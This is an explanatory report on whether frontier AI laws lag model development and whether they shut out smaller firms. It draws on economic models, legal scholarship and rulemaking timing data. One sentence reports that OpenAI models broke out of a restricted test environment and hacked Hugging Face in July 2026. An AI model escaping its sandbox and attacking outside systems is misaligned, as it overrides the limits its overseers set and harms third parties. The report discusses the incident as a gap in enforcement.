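# Are AI rules slower than AI development, and do rules for frontier labs keep others out?

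## How AI rules are made and how frontier models are developed

Frontier AI regulation means the laws and official procedures aimed at companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December.

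Critics of such laws often argue that governments work in years while AI companies work in months, so a rule applies only after the models that prompted it are gone. They also argue that rules written for the largest companies end up protecting those companies, because smaller ones cannot afford to comply. The first objection has supporters inside government too. "Governments consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months," the British member of Parliament Darren Jones said in an article that The Indian Express carried in September 2026. Both objections make factual claims, and testing them requires some knowledge of how officials make rules and how companies develop models.

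### Three durations

Lawyers call the mismatch between technology and law the pacing problem. The phrase comes from the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). In it, the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technologies were speeding up while legislatures gridlocked and regulations became harder to change, which left some technologies under obsolete rules and others under none. An older, related idea is Collingridge's dilemma, that regulators know too little when they act early and can change too little when they act late. Regulatory lag is the time between a change in a technology and the point at which a rule fitted to it applies.

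"Regulation is slow" can refer to any of three durations, and they need not move together.

The time to make a rule runs from the first proposal to the day it binds someone. In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law, the Parliament and the Council of member governments amend it, the three negotiate a final version, and the duties start on later dates. The Commission proposed the AI Act in early 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Drafting often takes less time than the steps that follow. In April 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, quickly wrote a bill to require safety tests of AI models. Five months later, The Indian Express reported that no vote on it was expected soon.

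The time to decide a case is how long an authority takes, once a rule applies, to settle what it means for one model or company. It depends heavily on the kind of rule. Under an approval rule, a developer may not release a product until an authority agrees, as with a new medicine. Under a disclosure rule, the developer may release at any time but must publish or report specified information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly disclosure rules. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, is closer to an approval rule because it would bar developers from releasing advanced systems unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme. An approval rule can delay every later model, while a disclosure rule may delay none, however long either took to pass. A delay matters more when the release interval, the time between one developer's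 successive models, is short. A 30-day wait is about a full interval for a company that releases monthly, but only about a twelfth of one for a company that releases yearly.

The last step is revising a rule that no longer fits. This can take much less time than making one, because a legislature can delegate part of the work. In *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Tekla Emborg pointed to delegated acts, which let the European Commission change non-essential parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. Such an act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Emborg's example was the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. She acknowledged that elected bodies lose some of their say and that companies may be less certain about which rules will cover them.

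### From experiments to release

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the network, which means running it over enormous amounts of data and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide development into stages but warn that the stages overlap in practice. Rules can apply to each stage in a different way.

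Research comes first and takes most of the money. Companies run small experiments, generate artificial data, test which ideas still work at larger scale and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final runs behind released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. Three companies is a small sample, though they differ considerably in size and business. Few rules apply at this stage, and the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Indian Express described the case as murky for European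 enforcers because the breach happened during testing.

The main training run, or pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Its size is what most AI laws measure. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. To a first approximation:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

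A chip that peaks at about 10^15 operations a second might achieve 30% of that, and both figures are within the range Denain and Wu assume. Fifty thousand such chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 11 weeks, and at $2 per chip-hour the run would cost about $185 million. Developers have to plan these quantities in advance, so they usually know before the run starts whether the model will cross a legal threshold. This makes pre-training a practical point at which to require them to notify an authority, long before there is a product to examine.

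After the main run, developers refine the model in post-training, where they train it on chosen examples, reward it for good answers, and test it repeatedly until they are satisfied with the results. Bengio and colleagues found that capability gains increasingly come from this stage and from letting models compute for longer when in use. A company can therefore release several products under different names from one main run. Google's 2026 releases show that products can appear much faster than new base models. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) contrasted that pace with the company's delayed flagship. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company was training Gemini 4 and that the next generation needed much larger base models. In the same week, according to 9to5Google (2026), he promised smaller models almost monthly. The first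 Gemini 4 models followed in October, and by mid-November, Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* noted, one introduced on October 1 had already been replaced. A law will therefore look slower when compared with the time between product releases than with the time a company needs to build a new base model.

A company's own staff often use a model before the public does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, for real work and not just for tests. Such systems often run with fewer safeguards and wider access, including the ability to change company code or launch training runs. This stage can last weeks. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and published its *System Card* (2026),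 which describes the model and its tests, six weeks later, on April 7.

The law is least settled on models that developers use internally. California and New York require public transparency reports when a developer releases a model to a third party, but they also require large developers to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, and neither statute defines the word. In Europe, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the Act covers internal use as an open question, with respectable arguments on both sides. Kwon and Casper lean towards coverage, because the Act extends to systems that a provider puts into service for its own use. The congressional bill would formally cover internal models, but its ban applies only to release outside the developer's custody,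 so it would have little effect on a company that never released a model.

Most rules apply at release because it is publicly visible. Release takes two main forms. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's computers, without receiving the weights (the model's trained parameters), while anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model, and European authorities can order it to do so or block the model. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so a rule meant to prevent harm from an open-weight model has to take effect before release.

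Developers then keep updating the model for as long as it is in service, which makes it hard to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March it may be much more capable, yet no single change was big enough to trigger a report, because under the American state laws the company sets the criteria for a substantial modification. The EU's code of practice calls for a fresh assessment when capabilities change materially. This suits the technology better but still leaves the first judgement to the developer.

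### Thresholds and the companies above them

Legislators have mostly used two kinds of threshold to set which developers a rule covers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty applies, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A revenue threshold is the equivalent for annual sales, such as $500 million. The AI Act uses compute to help identify a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". This is its category for the most capable models, and it carries the Act's heaviest model-level duties.

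Training compute has the advantage that a company can calculate it early, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months, and a threshold that once covered one or two models will cover many more unless it is raised. The compute figure also leaves out the experiments that precede the final run, so it understates how much compute the first company to reach the frontier needs. A follower that learns from the leader's results may need less.

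A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them, all American-owned, and estimates how much computing capacity each was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval |
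|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These totals include the capacity used to serve customers as well as for research and training. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies, so a newcomer does not have to build data centres but does need enough money to rent computing capacity. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026.

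A list of companies by computing capacity misses some whose models perform nearly as well as the leaders'. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, put Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its index. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Smaller companies can build on open-weight models without paying for a frontier training run, but the largest of these models are not cheap to use. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the serving configuration listed by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, calls for 64 or more AI chips.

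### The two claims in testable form

The objection that AI rules are too slow can be tested as a specific claim, that a rule applies too late to affect the models it was written for. The claim is false if a developer tested, documented, delayed or withheld those models because of the rule, even before it took effect, since companies prepare for laws they expect. It holds if developers retired the models before the rule changed anything about them.

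Many real cases will fall between the two, with a rule that comes too late for the models it was written for but still covers their successors. Whether such a rule is still useful depends on how it defines what it covers. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act addressed systems built for specific purposes and didn't define general-purpose AI, which left a gap when ChatGPT arrived. A duty on any model above a stated amount of compute is less vulnerable to that kind of surprise, although it has the ageing problem already described.

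The competition claim is that a rule for large developers reduces the number of others who can build AI. These others could be would-be frontier developers, companies that train smaller models, or firms that adapt someone else's open-weight model, and a rule might hinder the first group without affecting the third. Testing the claim requires comparing their number under the rule with what it would have been without the rule. A before-and-after count isn't enough, because the rising price of training reduces the number even without a rule.

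The usual argument that rules for frontier labs keep others out rests on fixed compliance costs, the costs of obeying a rule that do not grow with the size of the firm. A safety report that costs the same to write at any company takes a larger share of a small company's budget. A threshold that exempts small companies should spare them this cost, unless their customers demand the same paperwork or they limit their own growth to stay below it. Regulatory capture, the shaping of a rule or a regulator to serve the firms it regulates, is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. A large developer may lobby for a law that turns out to keep nobody out, or oppose one that excludes its rivals.

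## Theory: why rules may come late and favour large firms

Collingridge's dilemma differs from the pacing problem, though people often treat them as the same. David Collingridge, who set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), thought that early rules fail because nobody knows enough to write them well. A legislature that worked twice as fast would ease the pacing problem, but it would still lack that knowledge.

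### Collingridge's dilemma

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, rebuilt the argument as a formal dilemma. With its unstated assumptions filled in, it runs:

1. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are or will be, and they must be able to change the technology.
2. While the technology is young they could change it easily, but they cannot foresee its harms well enough to justify doing so.
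3. Once the harms are obvious, other technologies and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.
4. Every technology is in one of these two states.

Attempts at control therefore fail whether they come early or late. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about these problems but can do little about them quickly. More research in 1908 might not have helped much. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that young technologies are still changing and that their effects show only once products spread through the economy.

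The fourth step is the weakest. Croy pointed out that most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and entrenchment. His example was the electric car in 1990, which was new, but whose consequences people could forecast far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. A company planning its next language model is in a similar position, since it can learn from its earlier ones. But those are a poor guide to abilities that no earlier model had, so the dilemma still has some force for the models that worry legislators most.

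Collingridge still thought some control was possible, and advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo easily. Croy objected that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict the harm cannot tell how much to spend on it. His objection seems right against always choosing the most correctable option, but it is weaker against keeping some correctable options open, which Croy himself accepted. For AI, this more modest advice favours closed models, which a developer can still withdraw. It also applies to rules, since a mistaken threshold is easier to correct if officials can amend it in months than if changing it takes a new statute.

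### Slowing down to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses an economic model to study how fast people should adopt a new technology if they learn about its dangers over time. The model economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. If it does, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of them cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

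When the new technology suits every sector equally well, society should switch a sector over once:

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gO) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gN)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, gN and gO are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. Damage after a disaster is δ times N. μ is the current probability that a disaster is on its way, λ is the rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The left side is the extra output available now, and the right side is the yearly risk of getting stuck in a disaster, multiplied by everything the sector would lose from then on.

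In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average, that half the sectors using the technology get stuck, and that damage ranges from one to five times output. The discount rate is 4% and the old technology grows at 2% a year. Putting these values into the condition gives the following path.

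| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is still coming | Sectors that should have switched, new technology growing 2.6% a year | The same, growing 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. The last two columns show that, oddly, adoption of the faster-growing technology should start slightly earlier but take almost 60 years to complete, instead of a little over 40. This is because future damage grows with the technology, which enters the model through the term ρ − gN. A dollar of damage per year therefore counts as about $71 at the lower growth rate and $500 at the higher one. Waiting a few years, meanwhile, gives up little of the benefit when most of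 it lies far in the future.

That multiplication also shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. In the model, damage to a stuck sector continues forever and keeps growing. If someone found a repair within ten years, the factor of 500 would fall below ten, and most of the case for waiting 60 years would disappear. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that the odd result reverses when damage is smaller than the output the technology produces. In that case, faster growth means that adoption should be faster, though still gradual. They ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution, and the 40- and 60-year figures are best read as illustrations.

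A more robust finding is that a firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, whatever the exact numbers. A tax on use can correct this if it equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. If the government cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it can still improve on having no rule by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free. So slowing AI down is not in itself an objection to a rule. Delay in making the rule is still harmful, because firms adopt too fast until it arrives and some of what they do is irreversible. The model also covers businesses that use a technology, whereas frontier rules mostly bind the companies that build it. For example, a hospital could wait ten years to adopt AI while developers trained new models every month.

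In the model, people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist who commented on an early version, thought this assumption produced the result. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced it with learning by doing. The more widely people use AI in the first of his model's two periods, the more likely they are to discover a harm before the second.

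Suppose that full adoption yields a benefit of 1 in each period, with a 30% chance that it also causes a loss of 4. Over the first period alone, the expected value of adoption is negative, at 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But adoption also reveals whether the harm is real. Society stops if it is, and gains another 1 in the second period if it is not (a 70% chance). With the second period discounted by a tenth, the expected total is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.43, so adopting at once is the better choice.

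This result depends on being able to stop. If adoption were irreversible, the same gamble would be worth −0.38. With a lower probability of harm, say 20%, irreversible adoption becomes worthwhile, but the best first step in Gans's model would be to adopt about two-thirds of the way and keep the rest in reserve. So the two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest. They differ mainly over which harms people can discover in a laboratory and which appear only in use, and the answer probably varies by harm. For example, testers can check before release whether a model helps to write malicious software, but they can hardly test what it will do to schoolchildren's learning.

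Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning at once. Their regulator does not know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants, but does know that the firm gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in, setting it where the regulator would stop if it controlled the technology itself with only its own information. A firm that knows more may choose to go slower, and they prove that this never leaves society worse off. When the technology has a finite number of levels, this cap is also the only policy with the best worst-case outcome that the regulator would still want to carry out later.

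This is closer to a series of permissions, each larger than the last, than to a disclosure rule or a one-time approval. It makes regulatory lag more important, because a cap that officials fail to adjust for three years is no longer the policy in the proof. The regulator must also be able to measure scale, which is easier for training compute than for the many ways customers use a model.

Waiting can also give people time to make a technology safer. How much safer depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator that promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe but also, for fear of losing ground to a rival, to delay AI by no more than a year. In his scenario, the final model's risk starts at 57 times the cap. Even if the lab put all of its computing into safety research, it would need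 at least 17.2 of the 30 months available to bring the risk down to the cap. Safety research therefore has to be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, or the regulator will break one of its promises. At a productivity slightly above this minimum, one policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The inputs are the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and other forecasters would choose very different ones. Whatever the inputs, a regulator that fixes both the risk and the delay can keep its promises only if safety research is productive enough, which it does not control.

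### Whether law really trails technology

All of these models start with a technology that has no suitable rule. Some legal scholars doubt that this is the usual situation.

Meg Leta Jones's *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2017) traces the pacing problem to technological determinism, the belief that technology advances by its own logic and society adjusts afterwards. If that were true, Jones argues, a new technology would strain society, existing law would fall short, and legislators would make the necessary changes, wherever the technology arrived. She compares the printing press, cameras, computers, drones and the internet across countries and periods and finds no such pattern. She argues that whether a technology counts as new enough to need a law is partly a political decision.

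Frontier AI fits this quite well. The same models were on sale in the EU and across the US, yet the EU and California passed laws for their developers while a bill in Congress waited for a vote. Technology cannot explain that difference. But Jones's evidence doesn't show that laws arrive in time, since they can also be late for political reasons.

Lyria Bennett Moses objects on more practical grounds in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), observing that old law usually applies to new technology without confusion. Traffic rules, for example, covered cars with electric windows. A Massachusetts court readily accepted a typed name at the end of an email as a signature because earlier courts had accepted one on a telegram. People remember the exceptions rather than the thousands of rules that kept working.

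She sorts the exceptions into four kinds. First, new conduct may need a special law. Second, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies to new conduct. Third, an existing rule may cover too much or too little because its drafters did not have the technology in mind. Fourth, a rule may have lost its justification, as when railways undercut a property rule's assumption that a right of way would serve a neighbouring plot. Only the first kind calls for something like a frontier AI statute. Courts can often settle the second in ordinary cases.

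A popular remedy is to write "technology-neutral" laws, which avoid naming particular devices. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, doubts that drafting alone can solve the problem, since no drafter can foresee every new use. She puts more trust in the institutions that update the law, including courts, agencies and law reform bodies. On this view, the speed with which a legislature passed its first AI law is weak evidence of how well the legal system will cope with later generations of models.

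*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) goes much further. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks that legislators should mostly leave new technology alone because the general law of contract, negligence, property and crime can already handle it. He describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that has recurred from the printing press to ChatGPT. He argues that legislators who act early lack the detailed knowledge they need, and that bad early rules tend to stay because the procedures for changing them have become so burdensome that agencies avoid using them. He accepts some legal change if it is "rare, modest, and general".

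### An old crime and an uncovered hazard

If a criminal uses AI to clone a finance director's voice, then phones an employee and gets him to transfer $200,000, that is fraud. The law forbids obtaining money by deception, whether with a forged letter or a neural network. Police may struggle to find the caller, and cheap voice cloning may lead to many more such calls, but a new definition of fraud would not help with either problem.

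Suppose a developer learns from its own tests that an unreleased model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids. The developer keeps using the model internally with weak security. It hasn't deceived or injured anyone, so there is no victim who could sue, and general law usually doesn't require it to tell officials what it found.

Dickinson's argument is convincing for the voice clone but much less so for the grid. His best reply would be that fear of a lawsuit makes the company careful beforehand, but that fear is too weak when the damage could far exceed what the company is worth. If there is a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. A company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. It therefore has about a hundredth of the incentive it should have to take care. In Bennett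 Moses's terms, the grid case is the first kind of exception, where new conduct may need a special law.

The arguments about timing also apply differently to the two cases. Collingridge's second step fails for the voice clone, since people have understood fraud for centuries. In the grid case, officials know little, but the developer already knows something and can still change the model or restrict access to it, so a duty to report would give officials more information before the technology became entrenched. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay depends on the damage being large and irreversible. Damage to the grid would meet that condition, while a bank can respond to voice cloning by calling customers back before it moves their money. Gans's advice to learn through use is tolerable for telephone fraud, where each incident costs thousands of dollars, but would be reckless for the grid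 if testers could learn the same thing in a laboratory.

Critics who say that AI law is too slow should therefore be able to name a harm that no rule covered. There may be many such harms.

### Who gets the rule they want

Waiting also makes regulation politically harder. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes a race between policymakers and the industry they may want to regulate, in which companies gain political influence as they grow in the market. In Collingridge's third step, a technology becomes hard to change because people depend on it. Callander adds that its makers gain the means to resist change. A legislature that waits for better knowledge will then face stronger opposition, or companies that are better placed to write the rules themselves.

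George Stigler's classic *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. Governments can grant an industry subsidies, keep out new entrants, hold back substitutes and fix prices, and politicians need votes and money. A small group with a lot to gain will organise to make the exchange, while the many people who each lose a few dollars will not find it worthwhile to organise against it. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson quotes this line and expects Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

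Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers used more trucks and where railways carried freight over long distances, on which trucks competed with them less. Both patterns suggest that officials responded to organised interests as well as to the strength of the roads.

Stigler argued that small firms have more political influence than their market share would give them, because they have votes and sympathy. When the US government rationed the right to import oil, small refiners received more than their share. People who cite his article to show that regulation favours the biggest firms tend to leave this part out. His theory predicts that the better-organised side wins, which need not be the larger companies. Frontier developers can organise easily because they are few and rich, but investors,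 start-ups and the companies that build on open-weight models can organise too. Theory cannot settle what the labs asked legislators for, which is a matter of record.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. They compared this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing is expensive and may fail, whereas making competitors less efficient can be profitable immediately, even if none of them closes. For this to work, the market price must rise by more than the large firm's own average cost. Suppose a new requirement adds $1 to the large firm's cost per unit and $4 to its rivals', and the price rises by $3 as the rivals cut back. The large firm now earns $2 more on each unit it sells.

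That condition may be hard to meet in AI. A yearly safety report costs the same however many questions a model answers, so a rival that stays in business has no reason to charge more per question. Such a cost helps the leader only if it drives rivals out or stops new ones from entering. Customers may also be able to switch to an open-weight model whose developer the rule does not cover, in which case the price will hardly move and the leader will pay for its own report with little gain.

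### A fixed cost of $5 million

If a firm has R dollars in annual revenue and complying with a rule costs it F dollars a year, compliance takes up F/R of that revenue. We can illustrate this by setting F at $5 million, a round number, and comparing a rule that applies to every firm with one that exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Share taken, no exemption | Share taken, exemption below $500 million |
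|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $100 million | 5% | 0% |
| $499 million | 1% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the rule could easily put the smallest firm out of business. Even with a healthy profit margin of 10%, the firm earns only $2 million a year, less than half of what the rule costs. Dickinson gives a real example from social media, where Mississippi requires platforms to verify that users are at least 18. Bluesky, a small competitor of the major platforms, stopped operating in the state. Another, Mastodon, said it did not have the means to comply.

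The exemption removes this burden completely for a firm with $20 million in revenue, so the firm that has just reached $500 million now pays the largest share of its revenue. The rule still favours the largest firms over medium-sized ones, because a company with $50 billion in revenue pays a hundredth of the share that one with $500 million does. But a cost of 1% of revenue rarely determines whether a firm survives.

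A would-be frontier developer may sell almost nothing while spending investors' money on chips, so comparing its compliance costs with its revenue can mislead. A compliance cost of $5 million is under 3% of the $185 million training run worked out earlier, and a smaller share still if the experiments before the run are counted. A company that can pay for the run can also pay for compliance, so the rule does not keep out any company that could otherwise reach the frontier. The fixed-cost argument is much stronger for companies that train small models or adapt other people's, but a well-placed threshold exempts them.

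A threshold can create a problem for a firm about to cross it. If crossing a $500 million revenue threshold costs a company $5 million a year, and it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $25 million of sales to earn that back. With revenue between $500 million and $525 million, it would have made more profit by staying just under the threshold. It might therefore put off a contract until January, split off part of the business if the law does not count affiliated companies together, or sell itself to a larger developer. The buyer already has a compliance department, so the rule adds little to its costs, and an exemption meant to protect small firms could help a large one absorb them.

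This matters less for companies that grow quickly. A company that grows by 5% a year would spend a year in the awkward range. One that doubles its revenue every year would pass through it in less than four weeks, and would have little reason to stop growing to save $5 million. Legislators can also narrow the range by phasing duties in. If the first duties cost $1 million and the rest applied only at $1 billion in revenue, a company at the first threshold would need $5 million of extra sales to break even.

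A compute threshold works similarly, except that the firm gives up capability instead of revenue. A developer might stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations and accept a slightly weaker model. Either kind of exemption also reduces safety. A revenue threshold, for example, would miss a company with no sales and a very dangerous model.

The $5 million also excludes the cost of waiting. Suppose a start-up has $36 million in the bank, spends $3 million a month and has nothing to sell until its first model comes out. A three-month approval would use up $9 million, a quarter of its money, even if the paperwork were free. A large developer in the same queue keeps selling its existing models. Under an approval rule, a slow regulator can therefore keep small companies out even if nobody intends it.

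## How long rules take and how long models take

American legal scholars have argued for more than thirty years about whether federal agencies have become too slow. Critics say that courts, Congress and the White House have each added steps to rulemaking until agencies can hardly finish a rule, a problem they call ossification. The debate long predates efforts to regulate AI, but it led researchers to time thousands of rules.

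An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment and then publishes a final rule. The proposed and final rules are dated, so the time between them is easy to measure. The work before the proposal is much harder to date, and much of the disagreement among the studies arises because some include that work and others don't.

### Two ways of timing an American rule

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) measured how long 2,718 Department of the Interior rules from 1950 to 1990 took to go from proposal to final rule. Yackee and Yackee chose this department because its main agencies existed throughout the period and its work ranges from endangered species to mining. Up to 1975, the department finished about 90% of its rules within a year of proposing them. From 1976, roughly when critics say ossification set in, it finished only 65% within a year and needed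 about two years to reach 90%.

The department did slow down, but it also issued over 50% more rules a year than before. It still turned about 88% of its proposals into final rules, and only 17 rules took five years or longer. Officials spent some of the extra time explaining their decisions. In a 1959 rule for two national parks in Utah, they wrote only that they had considered "all relevant matters presented". For a 1986 rule on signs and structures in a Washington park, they wrote nearly 6,000 words in reply to public comments.

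*In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), by the law professor Cary Coglianese, describes an earlier study by the Yackees. The study followed 14,495 rules that agencies across the federal government began between 1988 and 2006, and most became final well within two years. Rules that the White House had to review moved faster than others, except for a small minority that had already got stuck. The Yackees guess that agencies pay more attention to the rules they have to send there. The difference in speed doesn't show that review itself saves time.

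The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that rules took much longer. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) covers 16 important rules that four agencies issued between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average, counted from when each agency thought it had started work. The average was just over one year for the financial regulator's four rules, just over three years for the transport department's rules, and five and a half years for rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Food and Drug Administration averaged seven years, mainly because one rule on drug labels took almost 14. GAO picked the rules at random within these agencies but warned that they do not represent all rules.

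GAO also gave the length of each stage, which makes it possible to time its rules in the Yackees' way.

| | Yackee and Yackee, 1976–1990, from proposal | GAO, from proposal | GAO, from start of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within one year | about 65% | 50% | 13% |
| Finished within two years | about 90% | 63% | 38% |

The first two columns differ because GAO chose more significant rules, and the last two differ because one counts from an earlier starting point. At the two-year mark, each of these differences accounts for about half of the gap between the studies. This split is rough because there are only 16 rules, so a single rule shifts a percentage by about six points.

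Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, made both objections to the Yackees' study. He cited research by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters on 90 EPA rules, on which the agency spent an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. He also argued that only the hundred or so rules a year with high economic stakes are ossified, and that averages over thousands of routine rules hide them. The second objection is stronger. Pierce took the first too far when he used the EPA ratio to suggest that most of the Yackees' two-year rules took six to eight years. That ratio comes from standards for toxic air pollution, which are the kind of contested rule that he says differs from routine ones.

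Pierce blames judges most for slow rulemaking, because agencies write hundreds of pages to survive a lawsuit. As an example of what agencies could do without that burden, he cites the board that Congress set up in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. No court could review the board's decisions, and it took the necessary steps within five years, which was quick for a whole safety programme.

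When Pierce wrote, nobody had systematically timed high-stakes rules. The advocacy group Public Citizen later came close to doing so, counting from a rule's first appearance on the government's published agenda. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports its finding that economically significant rules took about two and a half years, or almost four at the EPA. The average was over four years when agencies first published an advance notice to gather views. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of only 13 months for its own sample, but the workplace safety agency's four rules took an average of ten years from proposal to completion.

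A federal rule for frontier developers would be technically difficult, and its opponents would have money for lawyers, so two and a half to four years is a more realistic guess than the Interior Department's one or two. That guess leaves out the time between a statute that gives an agency new power and the agency's first draft rule. *Handmaidens of the Legislature* finds that agencies routinely take years to produce that draft, and sometimes decades. A legislature can avoid this wait by putting the duties in the statute itself.

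The American laws for frontier developers passed so far are state laws, and there is less evidence on the states. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states and found that state agencies issue plenty of rules, though officials may overstate their own productivity. Research in this field examines whether agencies are slower than they used to be or than they should be. It does not compare them with the industries they regulate.

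### The EU and the standards bodies

The EU publishes better figures because every law starts with a dated proposal from the Commission. According to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, the 415 laws completed between July 2019 and July 2024 took an average of 20 months from proposal to signature. That average includes emergency measures on Brexit, the pandemic and Ukraine. Excluding laws passed under the urgent procedure, it was 24 months.

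Laws that passed at first reading, 86% of the total, took 17 months on average, and the rest took 39. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) gives almost the same figures for the previous five years, 18 and 39 months. Almost all of the slower laws in the later period were budget programmes that the Commission had proposed in 2018 and the 2019 election interrupted, so their 39-month average does not mainly reflect harder arguments.

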